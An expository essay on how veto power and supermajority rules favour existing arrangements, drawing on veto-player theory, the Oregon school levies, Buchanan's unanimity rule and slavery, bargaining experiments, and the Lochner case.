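# Why the power to block change favors whoever benefits from the status quo

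## How a power to block works, and what happens when nobody acts

A veto is the power to stop a decision. Presidents can veto bills, permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its resolutions, and in many countries an upper chamber can veto what the lower chamber passes. Rules that require more than a simple majority work in much the same way, because they let a minority stop what most voters want. A veto can prevent a new decision but can't undo an old one, so existing arrangements continue and the people who benefit from them keep benefiting. This asymmetry has defenders as well as critics, because it can keep both good and bad laws in force.

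Three housemates agreed to split the rent equally and to change the arrangement only if all three consented. One has a bedroom twice the size of the others'. After a year, the other two propose dividing the rent by floor area. The housemate in the large room refuses, and the equal split continues. Their house meeting is a *veto point*, a stage in a decision process at which someone can stop a proposal. Each housemate is a *veto player*, a person or body whose agreement a change requires. The equal split is the *baseline*, the state of affairs from which they measure change, so paying by floor area counts as a proposal and paying equally does not, though both are ways of dividing the same rent. The *fallback*, which economists often call the reversion point, is what takes effect if they reach no decision.

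In this house the fallback and the baseline are the same, but they can differ. Suppose the lease runs out in August, and the landlord will renew it only if all three housemates sign a new agreement on who pays what. If they don't agree, they all lose the house, so the housemate in the large room can no longer win just by saying no, even though she has the same veto as before.

### Three veto players on a line

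In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (2000) wanted to compare political systems across the usual categories (presidential or parliamentary, one chamber or two). He asked who has to agree before the law can change in each system, and called them veto players. In Greece, the parliament has to agree. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president have to agree, or two-thirds of each chamber can override the president. Tsebelis assumed that each veto player has a preferred policy and, given any two options, prefers the one closer to it.

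A policy, such as a tax or the strictness of a regulation, can be placed on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose three veto players prefer 20, 50 and 80, and the existing policy is 25. The player at 20 is only 5 points from her ideal, so she will accept nothing outside the range from 15 to 25. The other two will accept nothing below 25. No new policy suits all three, so 25 stands, even though two of the three want it higher and the player at 80 is 55 points from her ideal.

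If the same players follow the same rule but policy starts at 75, the players at 20 and 50 want a lower policy and accept nothing above 75. The player at 80 accepts only policies between 75 and 85, so policy stays at 75. The veto that helped the player at 20 now helps her opponent at 80, only because policy started at a different point.

No policy from 20 to 80 can be changed, because any move up hurts the player at 20 and any move down hurts the player at 80. Political scientists call such a range the *gridlock interval*. Policies below 20 or above 80 can change. If the policy is 10, all three players want a higher number, and the player at 20 will accept anything up to 30. The new policy depends on who writes the proposal. The player at 80 would propose 30, and the player at 20 would propose 20. Both are inside the interval, so whichever is adopted will stay. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis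 (2002) calls a player who can make take-it-or-leave-it proposals an agenda setter. The agenda setter's influence shrinks as the set of acceptable changes shrinks, and disappears when no change is possible.

The player at 50 does not affect which policies can be changed. Without her veto, the interval would still run from 20 to 80; in Tsebelis's term, the players on either side have "absorbed" her. Without the veto of the player at 80, the interval would shrink to 20 through 50, and a policy of 75 could be changed. The distance between the outermost players is therefore a better guide to how hard change is than the number of vetoes. In France, a right-wing majority got around President François Mitterrand's veto by changing procedure. When he refused to sign its ordinances, which required his signature, it passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.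 European governments made a larger change in 1987, when the Single European Act replaced unanimity with a qualified majority for many decisions. Hundreds of new laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years.

Real institutions are more complicated than three points on a line. A chamber of 435 members has no single ideal policy, and small changes can get past a set of chambers that would block a large one. Tsebelis uses this to explain why Bill Clinton's ambitious health-care plan failed in Congress while modest changes passed afterward. His analysis also leaves out side payments. In the shared house, the two in the small rooms might win their housemate's consent by taking over her share of the cleaning, and politicians often make similar bargains. A gridlock interval shows which policies vetoes protect when nobody can offer the veto player something in return for giving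 way.

Tsebelis says that whether people want stability or change depends on whether they like the existing policy, and he draws no general verdict for or against vetoes. He calls this point a tautology and is surprised at how often people forget it. His example is budget deficits, which political economists commonly attribute to divided governments. Tsebelis argues that having many veto players preserves whatever level of deficit a country is used to, high in Italy and low in Switzerland.

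### Counting voters equally and options unequally

Many voting bodies give no single member a veto and still make changing a rule harder than keeping it. This is usually explained using a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May published in 1952. May proved that, when a group chooses between two options, simple majority rule is the only method that meets a short list of conditions. *Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2003) restates them. The method must give a result, possibly a tie, for every pattern of votes. It must satisfy anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side matters, not who cast them. It must satisfy neutrality, which means that if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too. It must also respond to votes, so that extra support never hurts an option and one changed vote breaks a tie.

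Each vote in a list *v* is +1 or −1, and the result, *f*(*v*), is +1, −1, or 0 for a tie. Neutrality requires that *f*(−*v*) = −*f*(*v*). Majority rule is neutral because its result is the sign of the sum of the votes, and reversing every vote reverses that sign.

A supermajority rule is not neutral between options, because it requires more than half the votes to change something but not to keep it. Suppose an assembly of 100 needs 67 votes to change a law. If 60 members vote for the change and 40 against, the law stays. If every member switches sides, the law still stays. The rule is anonymous, since it doesn't matter which members cast the votes, but it puts those who want change at a disadvantage. It takes 67 members to replace the law and only 34 to keep it, so people who like the law need about half as many votes as people who don't. Unanimity, which the economist James Buchanan considered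 the ideal that practical rules fall short of, is the extreme case.

Some rules have the same effect as a supermajority rule without looking like one. *Absolute Voting Rules* (Vermeule 2005) compares a majority of those voting, which the US Congress uses to pass laws, with a majority of all elected members, which the legislatures of California and Minnesota use. Suppose that in a chamber of 100, 40 members vote yes, 20 vote no and 40 stay away or abstain. The bill passes if it needs a majority of the votes cast, and would pass even if it needed two-thirds of them. It fails if it needs a majority of all members, because that takes 51 votes. The 40 members who didn't vote have in effect voted to keep the existing law, without having to explain why.

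A second chamber can also raise the support a bill needs above a bare majority, even when each house votes by simple majority. In *Neutrality, Supermajority, and Its Institutional Implementations*, Przeworski (2009) imagines sorting the members of one legislature into two houses that must both approve a bill. If the sorting is random, a bare majority of the whole remains a bare majority in each house. If the bill's supporters cluster in one house, it needs more of them overall. Suppose 200 legislators are split into two houses of 100, and 60 percent of the supporters land in the lower house. The other 40 percent must number more than 50 to carry the upper house, so the bill needs more than 125 supporters, or over 62 percent of all legislators. By Przeworski's count, which excludes courts, about 80 percent of the world's representative institutions at the end of the twentieth century had either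 a second chamber with power over legislation or an outside actor, such as a president, who could block or delay it.

A power to block does not have to favor existing law. Goodin and List describe a symmetric supermajority rule, under which the assembly of 100 would need 67 votes either to adopt the change or to keep the old law. If the vote splits 60 to 40, neither option wins. They prove that any rule that gives a minority a veto and treats the options equally must allow ties of this kind, in which the side with more votes does not prevail. For matters that cannot stay open, they suggest letting judges extrapolate from what the assembly has already settled, or leaving the question to the member states of a federation. Each suggestion is still a fallback that somebody has to choose in advance.

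Przeworski imagines a supermajority rule that would favor change, under which intellectual property rights would expand automatically unless two-thirds of the legislature objected. He knows of no such rule anywhere. He points out that constitution-writers tie supermajorities to the status quo out of habit, and that logic doesn't require them to.

A voting rule can favor one outcome without being faulty. Many juries convict only by a unanimous or nearly unanimous vote, and most people accept the tilt toward acquittal. Michael Rappaport, in Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*, argues that a departure from neutrality shows only that the favored option needs a justification. He justifies supermajority votes on government spending by arguing that special interests get spending laws passed too easily. Even Przeworski accepts some grounds for exceptions, among them basic rights, expert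 knowledge and caution about untested alternatives. He objects that the usual devices are too broad, because they protect existing policy on every subject, whatever the policy is. This is a serious problem for their defenders, because an argument about spending bills may justify a higher threshold for those bills, but a second chamber or a presidential veto applies to everything, including many rules that nobody has offered a justification for.

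### When refusal does not keep the existing policy

In the cases described so far, a refusal leaves the existing policy in place. Tsebelis concedes in a note that "default outcome" would be more exact than "status quo", but uses the latter because the two usually coincide. They differ when inaction changes policy, as when a temporary law expires or an agency loses its funding and closes.

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) model a proposer, such as a school superintendent, who alone can put a budget on the ballot and who wants the largest budget that will pass. Voters can only accept or refuse it. If they refuse, a fallback already fixed by law takes effect. Each voter has an ideal budget and likes other budgets less the further they are from it. The proposer knows what the voters want.

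Suppose the median voter, with half the electorate on either side of her, wants to spend $800 per pupil and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If spending falls back to $600 when a proposal fails, she will accept any proposal between $600 and $1,000. Everyone who wants to spend more than she does will also accept $1,000, and together they make a majority. The superintendent therefore asks for $1,000 and gets it. More generally, if the median voter's ideal is *m* and the fallback *r* is below it, the largest budget that can pass is 2*m* − *r*. If the fallback is already at or above *m*, no increase can pass.

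| Fallback per pupil | Budget that results | Excess over what the median voter wants |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,600 | $800 |
| $400 | $1,200 | $400 |
| $600 | $1,000 | $200 |
| $800 | $800 | none |
| $900 | $900 | $100 |

When the fallback is zero, voters can veto every dollar, yet they end up with twice the budget the median voter wants. Romer and Rosenthal call this result seemingly perverse. A large majority of voters might be better off if the superintendent could levy some tax without their approval, because the threat to close the schools would then lose its force. The same reasoning made Romer and Rosenthal wary of a bill before Congress in 1976 that would have required lawmakers to reauthorize federal programs at least every five years. Supporters hoped that such a *sunset clause*, which ends a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, would eliminate useless programs. Romer and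 Rosenthal replied that an agency whose work most legislators consider indispensable could gain from a fallback of zero, since it could then ask for more.

The value of a veto depends on how good the outcome is for its holder if nothing passes. People who can live with that outcome can hold out for what they want, but those who dread it have to take what the proposer offers.

### The Oregon school referendums

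School finance in Oregon fit the model unusually closely. A district could raise a certain sum in property tax without a vote, and this was its fallback if voters rejected a larger amount in a referendum. The sum was roughly determined by a base that dated from 1916 and grew by 6 percent a year. A base of $10,000 in 1916 would have grown to almost $250,000 by 1971, while a district without a base had a fallback of zero. The people running schools in 1971 had no control over the fallback, so researchers could compare districts whose fallbacks differed for reasons dating back half a century.

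Voters did sometimes refuse, and schools closed as a result. Education Week's *Oregon County Closes Schools Indefinitely* (1981) reports that in November 1981, voters in the Estacada district rejected a $2.9 million tax increase by 1,784 votes to 1,635. They had already turned down four similar proposals within a year. The superintendent closed the schools that Friday. Employees received termination notices, and the district told its 2,500 students to make their own arrangements with neighboring districts.

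Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They related proposed spending to the fallback, controlling for family income, schoolchildren per family and the tax cost to a typical household of an extra dollar of spending. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to open its schools. Proposed budgets were about 14 percent higher where the fallback was just below that level than where it was just above, as one would expect if superintendents were using the threat of closure. Voters behaved as if state aid, which averaged $229 per student, did not exist. If they had counted it, the fallback would have been above the shutdown level in nearly every district, and most of the threat would have disappeared.

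Districts that lost a budget vote seldom asked for much less the next time. Of the 111 districts, 42 lost their first vote. Sixteen of them put the same budget on the ballot again, and three asked for slightly more. The other 23 asked for less, but only ten of those cut their request by more than 2 percent. All 42 eventually won, four of them on the fourth attempt.

This evidence comes from only one state and one year. The theory also predicted that superintendents would start with high proposals and then lower them, or at least learn from defeat, but Ladha and colleagues found little sign of either. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley examined 544 New York districts for the 1975–76 school year and found that large districts looked like budget-maximizers, but small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, concedes that the model puts "enormous,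 restrictive structure on the political process".

Oregon then changed the fallback. After nine school closures in eleven years, voters in May 1987 approved a measure that let districts levy up to the last amount their voters had approved (Ballotpedia, *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*). If voters refused a new levy, the district could now keep the old one. Before, a refusal had often meant that schools closed. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal compared the years before and after the change in *The twilight of the setter?* (2017), and found that the new "safety net" sharply limited the use of the fallback as a threat to win approval of relatively large budgets. This is a better test than comparing districts with different fallbacks, because the school system stayed the same, which removes many of the other differences that could mislead. However, a weak state economy was also making voters reluctant.

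Voters had the same right to reject school levies before and after 1987, but it went from helping people who wanted larger budgets to helping those who wanted smaller ones. By September 1987, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*, 37 of the state's 304 districts were relying on the safety net, which critics renamed the "safety noose". In Hillsboro, voters rejected a $2.5 million levy, and the district cut 50 teachers and stopped paying for sports.

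A proposer who can make repeated proposals may not need a bad fallback to get what she wants. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, model an agenda setter in a legislature who makes a series of proposals, adapting each one to the outcome of earlier votes. In many settings, including disputes over how to divide a budget, she gets her favorite outcome regardless of the initial default. A true veto player, whose consent is required at every step, would limit this power. That player could keep the initial default by refusing every proposal, so no sequence of proposals could leave them worse off than that.

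### What "doing nothing" can mean

People who say that a veto led to nothing may mean different things. The old rule may continue, as it did at 25 and at 75 on the scale, and whoever's position is closest to it gains by waiting. Or a preset fallback may take over, as in Estacada, and then waiting can hurt the people who cast the blocking votes.

A rule can also stay the same while the world changes around it. Oregon's safety net held tax levies at an old figure while costs kept rising. *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week* (Mathis, 1989) reported that revenue in the Josephine County school district was $800,000 below its level of two years earlier. The district had laid off 65 employees, had no music, art or physical-education teachers left, and for a time ran no school buses. Political scientists call this kind of change *drift*. Another familiar example is the US federal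 minimum wage, a dollar amount that loses value until Congress votes to raise it.

Drift can change which player benefits from a veto. In this example, the scale from 0 to 100 measures a fee in dollars at today's prices, and the three veto players again want 20, 50 and 80. The law sets the fee at $75, which suits the player at 80. Prices then double, so the $75 is worth only $37.50 at the old prices. The player at 80 would like to restore the fee, but the player at 20 refuses any increase, because inflation has moved the fee more than half of the way to her ideal without her proposing anything. Had the law set the fee at $25, the same inflation would have reduced its value to $12.50, which is too low even for her, and all three players would have voted to raise it.

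## James Buchanan's unanimity rule and the case of slavery

The best-known argument for giving everyone a veto comes from the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they imagined someone choosing a voting rule for her society without knowing which side of future votes she would be on. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, they argued that if reaching agreement took no time or effort, she would always require everyone's consent. Slavery is a hard test of their argument, because the veto that protects everyone from unwanted change also lets slaveowners block abolition.

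### The cost of being overruled and the cost of agreeing

When other people can make decisions for a person, some of those decisions will hurt her. Buchanan and Tullock called these harms *external costs*, a term economists had mostly used for the effects of private activity, such as smoke from a factory. They pointed out that a majority vote can also impose external costs, because the losers have to accept a decision they couldn't prevent and can't claim compensation for it.

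One of their examples is a large oil pool where many owners hold separate drilling rights. Each owner's drilling leaves less oil for the rest, so a limit on drilling could benefit them all. But if a majority sets the quotas, an owner with more modern equipment than his neighbors may get a quota that suits them and not him. He can rule this out only if the quotas require his consent.

Unanimity is hard to reach, because agreement takes time and anyone can hold out for a larger share. Suppose a group has *N* members and *k* of them must agree before it acts. Let *C*(*k*) be the external costs the chooser expects, and *D*(*k*) the costs of reaching a decision. As *k* rises, *C* falls, reaching zero when *k* = *N*, while *D* grows. She wants the *k* that makes *C*(*k*) + *D*(*k*) smallest. If *D* were always zero, she would pick *N*. Since it isn't, she will accept a lower number for many decisions,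 and the best number depends on what the group is deciding. Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason in this argument to single out a bare majority.

Requiring everyone's consent doesn't have to stop all change, because the people who gain from a change can pay the people who lose. Buchanan and Tullock wrote that the unanimity test is identical to a compensation test, if compensation means whatever payment secures agreement. Their example was a factory whose smoke damages nearby homes. The government could tax the homeowners and use the money to pay for equipment that removes the smoke. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that the externality was "only apparent and not real" if the homeowners wouldn't pay enough to cover the factory's losses, even when organizing the deal cost nothing.

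In this example, the homeowners who breathe the smoke pay the factory that makes it, because the factory starts out free to pollute. If the homeowners had started with a right to clean air, the factory would have had to buy their consent.

### "No other place from which to start"

Buchanan later turned this idea into a general account of politics. Meadowcroft (2023) explains in *Exchanges with and without the sword* that Buchanan saw politics as a kind of trade, in which people agree to change their rights because each expects to gain. The trade has to begin with the rights they hold now. Buchanan wrote that "there is no other place from which to start", and that accepting this starting point implied neither approval nor condemnation. He himself had a low opinion of the status quo, and called all existing constitutions failures because none did enough to protect citizens from the state.

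Buchanan insisted on consent because he didn't trust anyone but the people affected to judge whether a change was an improvement. An economist's belief that a reform would leave everyone better off is a guess about what other people want. The economist can test it by offering them the deal, including compensation that will actually be paid, and seeing whether they accept. Buchanan allowed an exception for "unreasonable" people, who block a change that would benefit them along with everyone else. He also gave no veto to third parties whose rights the change would not directly alter.

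Buchanan did not want every law to need unanimous support. People could unanimously adopt a constitution that let them pass ordinary laws by majority vote. A rational person would often agree to this because she would expect to win some votes, lose others, and avoid a great deal of bargaining. If the rules were to last long enough, she couldn't tell whether a particular rule would help or hurt her, so she would have reason to choose a fair one.

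The argument for unanimity is strong when people start out free and roughly equal. If everyone in such a society had a veto, no group could vote to enslave another. A majority that can take away an unjust privilege can usually take away a just one too, and the people it outvotes may not trust it to tell the difference.

### Whose consent did abolition need?

Abolition would take away a slaveowner's legal right. Neither of Buchanan's exceptions applies to him, because he isn't an outsider to the reform and he isn't refusing something that would benefit him. Meadowcroft and several earlier scholars conclude that, on Buchanan's principles, abolition needed the slaveowners' consent. Enslaved people had never consented to slavery, but the rule applies only to changes, and slavery was already the existing arrangement.

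Buchanan never drew this conclusion. Meadowcroft found only one direct reference to American slavery in his published work, a remark that its immorality helped bring about the Civil War. But Buchanan wrote about slavery in the abstract many times. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagined a world without law in which some people are strong enough to kill others. The weak might agree to work for the strong in exchange for their lives, and both sides would save the resources they had used for attack and defense. He admitted this might seem a "somewhat tortuous interpretation" of slavery, but he wanted a theory that could explain every institution, including the worst. He was not defending slavery, which he later said violates basic norms of fairness "in a self-evident sense".

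The philosopher David Gauthier objected that slaves would walk away if their masters removed the chains and guards. Buchanan replied in 1988 that we can call an arrangement coercive only by comparing it with an alternative the person could have had. If the master would have captured the slave anyway, an independent life was never available, so there is nothing to compare slavery with. This reply is weak because it treats the master's own threat as a fact of nature. By the same reasoning, a man who hands his wallet to an armed robber has made a bargain, since he could never have kept both his wallet and his life.

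Buchanan and Tullock warned that their analysis in *The Calculus of Consent* had little relevance to a society sharply divided by class, race or religion. That limit is fair, but Buchanan's later rule for reform does not include it. Under that rule, people in any society, however it came about, start with the rights they have and change them by agreement. Roger Congleton, one of his co-authors, wrote that if even slavery is compatible with the theory, it seems to offer no grounds for calling any social order illegitimate.

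### What Britain bought in 1833

Britain came close to the kind of deal Buchanan recommended. Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in August 1833, and it took effect a year later. The government set aside about £20 million to compensate slave owners in the colonies and made more than 40,000 awards. It borrowed £15 million of the money from Nathan Rothschild and Moses Montefiore, and British taxpayers finished repaying the debt in 2015.

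George William Hamilton, a planter and a member of Jamaica's House of Assembly, received £11,704 for the 671 people he held, or about £17 per person. The largest single payment went to James Blair, who had first entered Parliament in 1818 to protect the interests of West Indian planters.

The people who had been enslaved received no compensation. Under a system called apprenticeship, most of them had to keep working for their former masters in exchange for provisions. It was supposed to last four to six years, but after public pressure in Britain the colonial assemblies ended it in 1838. The freed people's labor was therefore part of what the owners received in return for emancipation. If the baseline had been freedom, the owners would have owed the freed people compensation for every year of slavery.

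Even this settlement did not meet Buchanan's standard of unanimity. Parliament fixed the total sum by an ordinary vote, and an owner who thought his share too small could not keep his slaves by refusing it. Under unanimity, each owner could have named his own price, and the last to agree could have asked for the most. The payments persuaded owners as a group to accept abolition, and Parliament's power to act without each owner's consent made the deal possible.

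There is still a case for compensating slaveowners. The economist Douglass North suggested that compensation helped Britain avoid a conflict like the American Civil War, and Meadowcroft accepts that paying owners might be the least bad choice if it frees people without a war. In the United States, the federal government compensated owners only in the District of Columbia, in 1862, after the war had begun. But the risk of war is a reason to offer owners money, and it does not give them a right to refuse every offer. With such a right, slavery could have continued for as long as one owner wanted it to.

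### Unequal options and unequal people

Michael Munger and Georg Vanberg (2021) begin their defense of Buchanan, in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, by quoting Clark Kerr, a president of the University of California: "The status quo is the only solution that cannot be vetoed." They distinguish two objections to unanimity that critics often confuse. One is that it treats options unequally, and so fails the neutrality condition in May's theorem. The other is that it treats people unequally, because those who happen to like the status quo can impose it on everyone else.

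In *Political Argument* (1965), the British philosopher Brian Barry argued that a unanimity rule can settle a dispute only after someone has picked a baseline. He imagined five people sharing a railway compartment with no sign to say whether smoking is allowed. Some want to smoke and others object. Someone will be unhappy either way, and nothing about the situation makes smoking or not smoking the "change" that needs special support. If smoking is allowed until everyone agrees to ban it, a single smoker can block the ban, and a single objector has the same power if smoking is banned until everyone agrees to allow it.

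In a 1969 article, the political scientist Douglas Rae considered a chooser much like Buchanan and Tullock's, who doesn't know how she will vote in future. He supposed that she minds seeing a proposal she favors blocked as much as seeing one she opposes passed. In a group of three where each member is equally likely to favor or oppose any proposal, she loses under majority rule only when both of the others disagree with her, which happens a quarter of the time. Under unanimity, she can block any proposal she opposes, but she loses whenever she favors one and at least one of the others doesn't, which happens three-eighths of the time. Majority rule is therefore better for her, unless she has reason to fear unwanted change more than unwanted continuity.

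In a 1975 article, Rae added that agreement at the start doesn't solve the problem, because people's circumstances and opinions change. An arrangement that everyone once accepted may lose almost all of its support. Under unanimity, the last person who benefits from it can still stop everyone else from changing it.

### Does the contractarian reply cover slavery?

Munger and Vanberg call these criticisms serious, but answer that anyone who complains that a rule protects a bad status quo needs a "measuring stick" for telling good arrangements from bad ones. People disagree about justice, and Buchanan doubted that anyone could find a standard of legitimacy that didn't depend on agreement. In a debate with the economist Warren Samuels, he asked what right the two of them had to impose their private values on others. Munger and Vanberg also note that rules have to be fairly stable to be useful,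 since people rely on them to predict what others will do.

Buchanan's appeal to agreement is a good reply to someone who wants to rewrite a tax code because she dislikes it, but it fails on its own terms when applied to slavery. The enslaved people never agreed to slavery, so slavery lacks everyone's consent just as forced abolition does. Agreement alone can't explain why slavery should be preferred to abolition. Buchanan's rule favors slavery because it was there first, which is what the critics complain about.

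Munger and Vanberg mention a milder reading of Buchanan, on which unanimous agreement is enough to make a change legitimate but isn't always necessary. On this reading, he doesn't condemn abolition without the owners' consent, but he doesn't defend it either, so the question of whether Parliament could legitimately free the slaves remains open.

Meadowcroft would repair the theory by adding a right of exit. Anyone could leave an arrangement they found intolerable, and accepting a bargain would count as consent only if they could have walked away from it. An enslaved person would then not need anyone's permission to go free. Buchanan valued exit, but he refused to make it a right that existed before any agreement, because he thought this would impose an outside value on the people making the agreement. The slavery case gives a good reason to impose it, since consent is weak evidence that an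 arrangement is acceptable when one side could not refuse.

### Who gets more when everyone can say no

Economists have tested parts of this argument in the laboratory. Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, put 48 Oxford students into groups of three to share £20. In each round, the group voted on one member's proposal. If it failed, the sum shrank by 10 percent and they tried again. Under majority rule, 87 percent of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70 percent under unanimity. Individual students also rejected more offers when they had a veto. When offered about 30 percent, the least that standard theory says they should accept, 64 percent refused under unanimity and 48 percent under majority rule.

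Proposals were also more equal under unanimity. Nearly all of them gave each of the three players at least 30 percent, while under majority rule more than three-quarters of proposals in the last ten periods gave one player nothing. Both results support Buchanan and Tullock, who expected unanimity to protect people from each other and to slow agreement.

Their argument also assumes that if a deal would benefit everyone, somebody will propose it. Fuad Ali examined this assumption in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), using AI language models that were each instructed to do the best they could for their own group. In conflict games played by GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, all at some group's expense. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone. In 60 unanimity games played by another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, the representative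 whose group stood to lose always asked for a plan that would help all three groups. The proposer usually ignored the request, and only six games ended in such a deal. That number rose to 31 when the proposer could also see how many groups would gain from each plan. The voters had approved every offer that helped everyone, so deals were missed because the proposer didn't offer them. The models knew all the payoffs and had only one offer per game, so these results may not carry over to human negotiators, who can talk and try again.

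The Oxford students all had the same fallback, but Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, studied bargaining between players whose fallbacks differ. Three players divide 100 tokens. After each failed vote, there is a one-in-three chance that the talks collapse and each player gets a preset fallback amount. Under unanimity, each player's predicted average payoff is her own fallback plus an equal share of what agreement adds. If the fallbacks are 0, 0 and 60, agreement adds 40 tokens, so the predicted payoffs are about 13, 13 and 73. Under majority rule they are 38, 38 and 25, because the player with the good fallback asks too much for her vote and the other two reach a deal without her.

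| Fallback (tokens) | Predicted under unanimity | Predicted under majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 38 |
| 0 | 13 | 38 |
| 60 | 73 | 25 |

In their experiment with 240 students in Bilbao, the differences were smaller but went in the predicted direction. Under unanimity, proposers offered an average of 51 tokens to the player with the fallback of 60, and 19 to a player with no fallback. First proposals passed 38 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent under majority rule. The player with the best fallback earned the most under unanimity, but under majority rule the others often left her out.

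This matters more for the slavery case than the equal shares in Oxford do. A master who keeps his slaves if talks fail has an excellent fallback, while the people he owns have a terrible one. Giving everyone a veto would let master and slaves share the gains from a new agreement, but the initial gap between them would remain. Buchanan had made much the same point about his imaginary slave contract, which he said permanently preserved the master's prior advantage.

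Unanimity can also produce unequal results without unequal fallbacks. *Some Unpleasant Bargaining Arithmetic?* (Eraslan and Merlo 2017) models three players who take random turns to propose, each with a project of a different size: 0.25, 0.8 or 1. They lose little by waiting. If everyone must agree, the player with the largest project can hold out for her own turn. Neither of the others can offer enough to win her vote, so she takes everything. The players' expected payoffs, from smallest project to largest, are 0, 0 and 0.86. If two votes are enough, the payoffs are 0, 0.37 and 0.46, because the middle player no longer needs her consent.

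### When only one side has a veto

Under Buchanan's rule everyone has a veto, but most real institutions give one to only some of the people affected. Slave societies were an extreme case, because owners could vote and sit in assemblies while the people they owned could do neither. *Voting And Vetoing* (Winter, 1994) found that members without a veto receive nothing in the equilibrium of a bargaining model. Real people are less ruthless than the model predicts, but *Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) found that adding one veto player slowed decisions in an experiment with groups of three. The players without a veto were also much more willing to compromise than the one who had it.

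The advantage can grow if each agreement becomes the fallback for the next. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, models three players who repeatedly divide a fixed sum. A proposal needs the votes of the veto player and one other, and if it fails, the previous division stays in force. The veto player can offer one of the others slightly more and keep the rest of what the third player had. The third player then has little to fall back on, so a small offer will win her vote next time. In the equilibrium Nunnari describes, the veto player ends up with almost everything, whatever the initial division was. In laboratory experiments, the veto player's share also rose over time, and the only stable divisions gave that player most of the money.

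Players without vetoes can sometimes defend one another. *Political Economy of Redistribution* (Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin, 2017) models people who oppose taking wealth from others like themselves because they expect to lose their own next. Giving more people a veto can weaken this protection, since people whose wealth is safe have less reason to defend those whose wealth isn't. Nunnari finds that this mutual defense can fail when the players can divide the money as finely as they like. In his model, it works better to let only the two players without vetoes make proposals. The veto player then keeps their initial share but can't increase it.

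## From Lochner to West Coast Hotel, when courts treated the common law as neutral

American courts can refuse to enforce laws they find unconstitutional, a power called *judicial review*. This makes a court a veto player that acts after the legislature. When a court strikes down a new law, the older rules apply again. Around 1900, the older rules on wages and working hours were mostly *common law*, the law of property, contract and injury that judges had built up case by case. The common law let an employer and a worker agree to almost any wage and hours. Five of the nine Supreme Court justices could keep those rules in place against the wishes of legislatures, unless the country amended the Constitution.

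The law professor Cass Sunstein argued that the Court blocked labor laws in these years because the justices considered the common law neutral. Historians have since shown that he was wrong about much of what the justices believed. His argument about treating existing law as a neutral baseline is harder to refute, because it applies to any court that demands a justification for new rules but not for old ones.

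### Due process and the police power

The Fourteenth Amendment, adopted after the Civil War, forbids a state to "deprive any person of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". This appears to require a fair procedure, such as a trial. By 1900, many judges also read it as a limit on what a law could do, however fair the procedure. They took "liberty" to include the right to make contracts. A state could restrict that right only under its *police power*, its general authority to protect public safety, health, morals and welfare. Judges decided whether a law really served one of those purposes.

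Judges also distrusted *class legislation*, their name for laws that helped or burdened a particular group without a good public reason. In *Lochner v. New York*, a history written for the case's centenary, David Bernstein (2005) traces this distrust back at least to Andrew Jackson's time. Labor laws that covered only one trade were especially open to this objection.

### The bakers' ten-hour day

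In 1887, unionized bakers in New York drafted a bill to limit their workday to ten hours, and the state assembly rejected it by 56 votes to 45. The union later persuaded a newspaper to investigate the city's basement bakeries. Its reporter described cockroaches on the walls and flour mixed in a tub that someone had used to wash a sick child's clothes. In 1895, the legislature unanimously passed the Bakeshop Act, which combined sanitary rules with a limit of ten hours a day and sixty a week for bakery employees.

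Some of the law's supporters had motives other than health. Bakers in the large bakeries rarely worked more than sixty hours a week. Bernstein shows that they and many of their employers wanted to impose the same limit on the small bakeries of Jewish, Italian and French immigrants, where people worked much longer hours for less pay. The union's newspaper promised its members that a ten-hour day would solve the problem of "cheap labor".

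Joseph Lochner owned a bakery in Utica and refused to sign a union contract. The union reported him to the factory inspectors twice. The second time, a court convicted him of employing Aman Schmitter for more than the legal limit of sixty hours in a week, and fined him $50. An association of bakery owners had been looking for a test case and took up his appeal. He lost by 3 votes to 2 in one New York court and by 4 to 3 in the next, then won by 5 to 4 in the US Supreme Court in 1905. The Supreme Court struck down the limit even though eleven of the twenty-one judges who voted in the three appeals had voted to uphold it.

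In his majority opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Lochner v. New York (1905)*, Justice Rufus Peckham started from the right to make contracts and looked for something that would justify interfering with it. He thought the hours limit could not be justified as a labor law, because bakers were as intelligent and capable as other workers, "in no sense wards of the state", and needed no help in bargaining over their hours. He also rejected it as a health law. Seven years earlier, in *Holden v. Hardy*, the Court had upheld an eight-hour day for Utah miners because of the dangers of working underground, but Peckham thought baking was not nearly so unhealthy. Almost every job affects health a little, he argued, and if that were enough, a state could limit the hours of lawyers and bank clerks too. "Are we all, on that account, at the mercy of legislative majorities?" he asked. He had no objection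 to the act's sanitary rules, but he suspected that the real purpose of the hours limit was to regulate hours rather than protect health.

His suspicion had some basis, given what the union and the large bakeries hoped to gain, but he applied it only to the sixty-hour limit. The limit's defenders had to give a health reason that would satisfy five justices, while nobody had to justify the rule it replaced, under which a baker worked whatever hours his employer could get him to accept.

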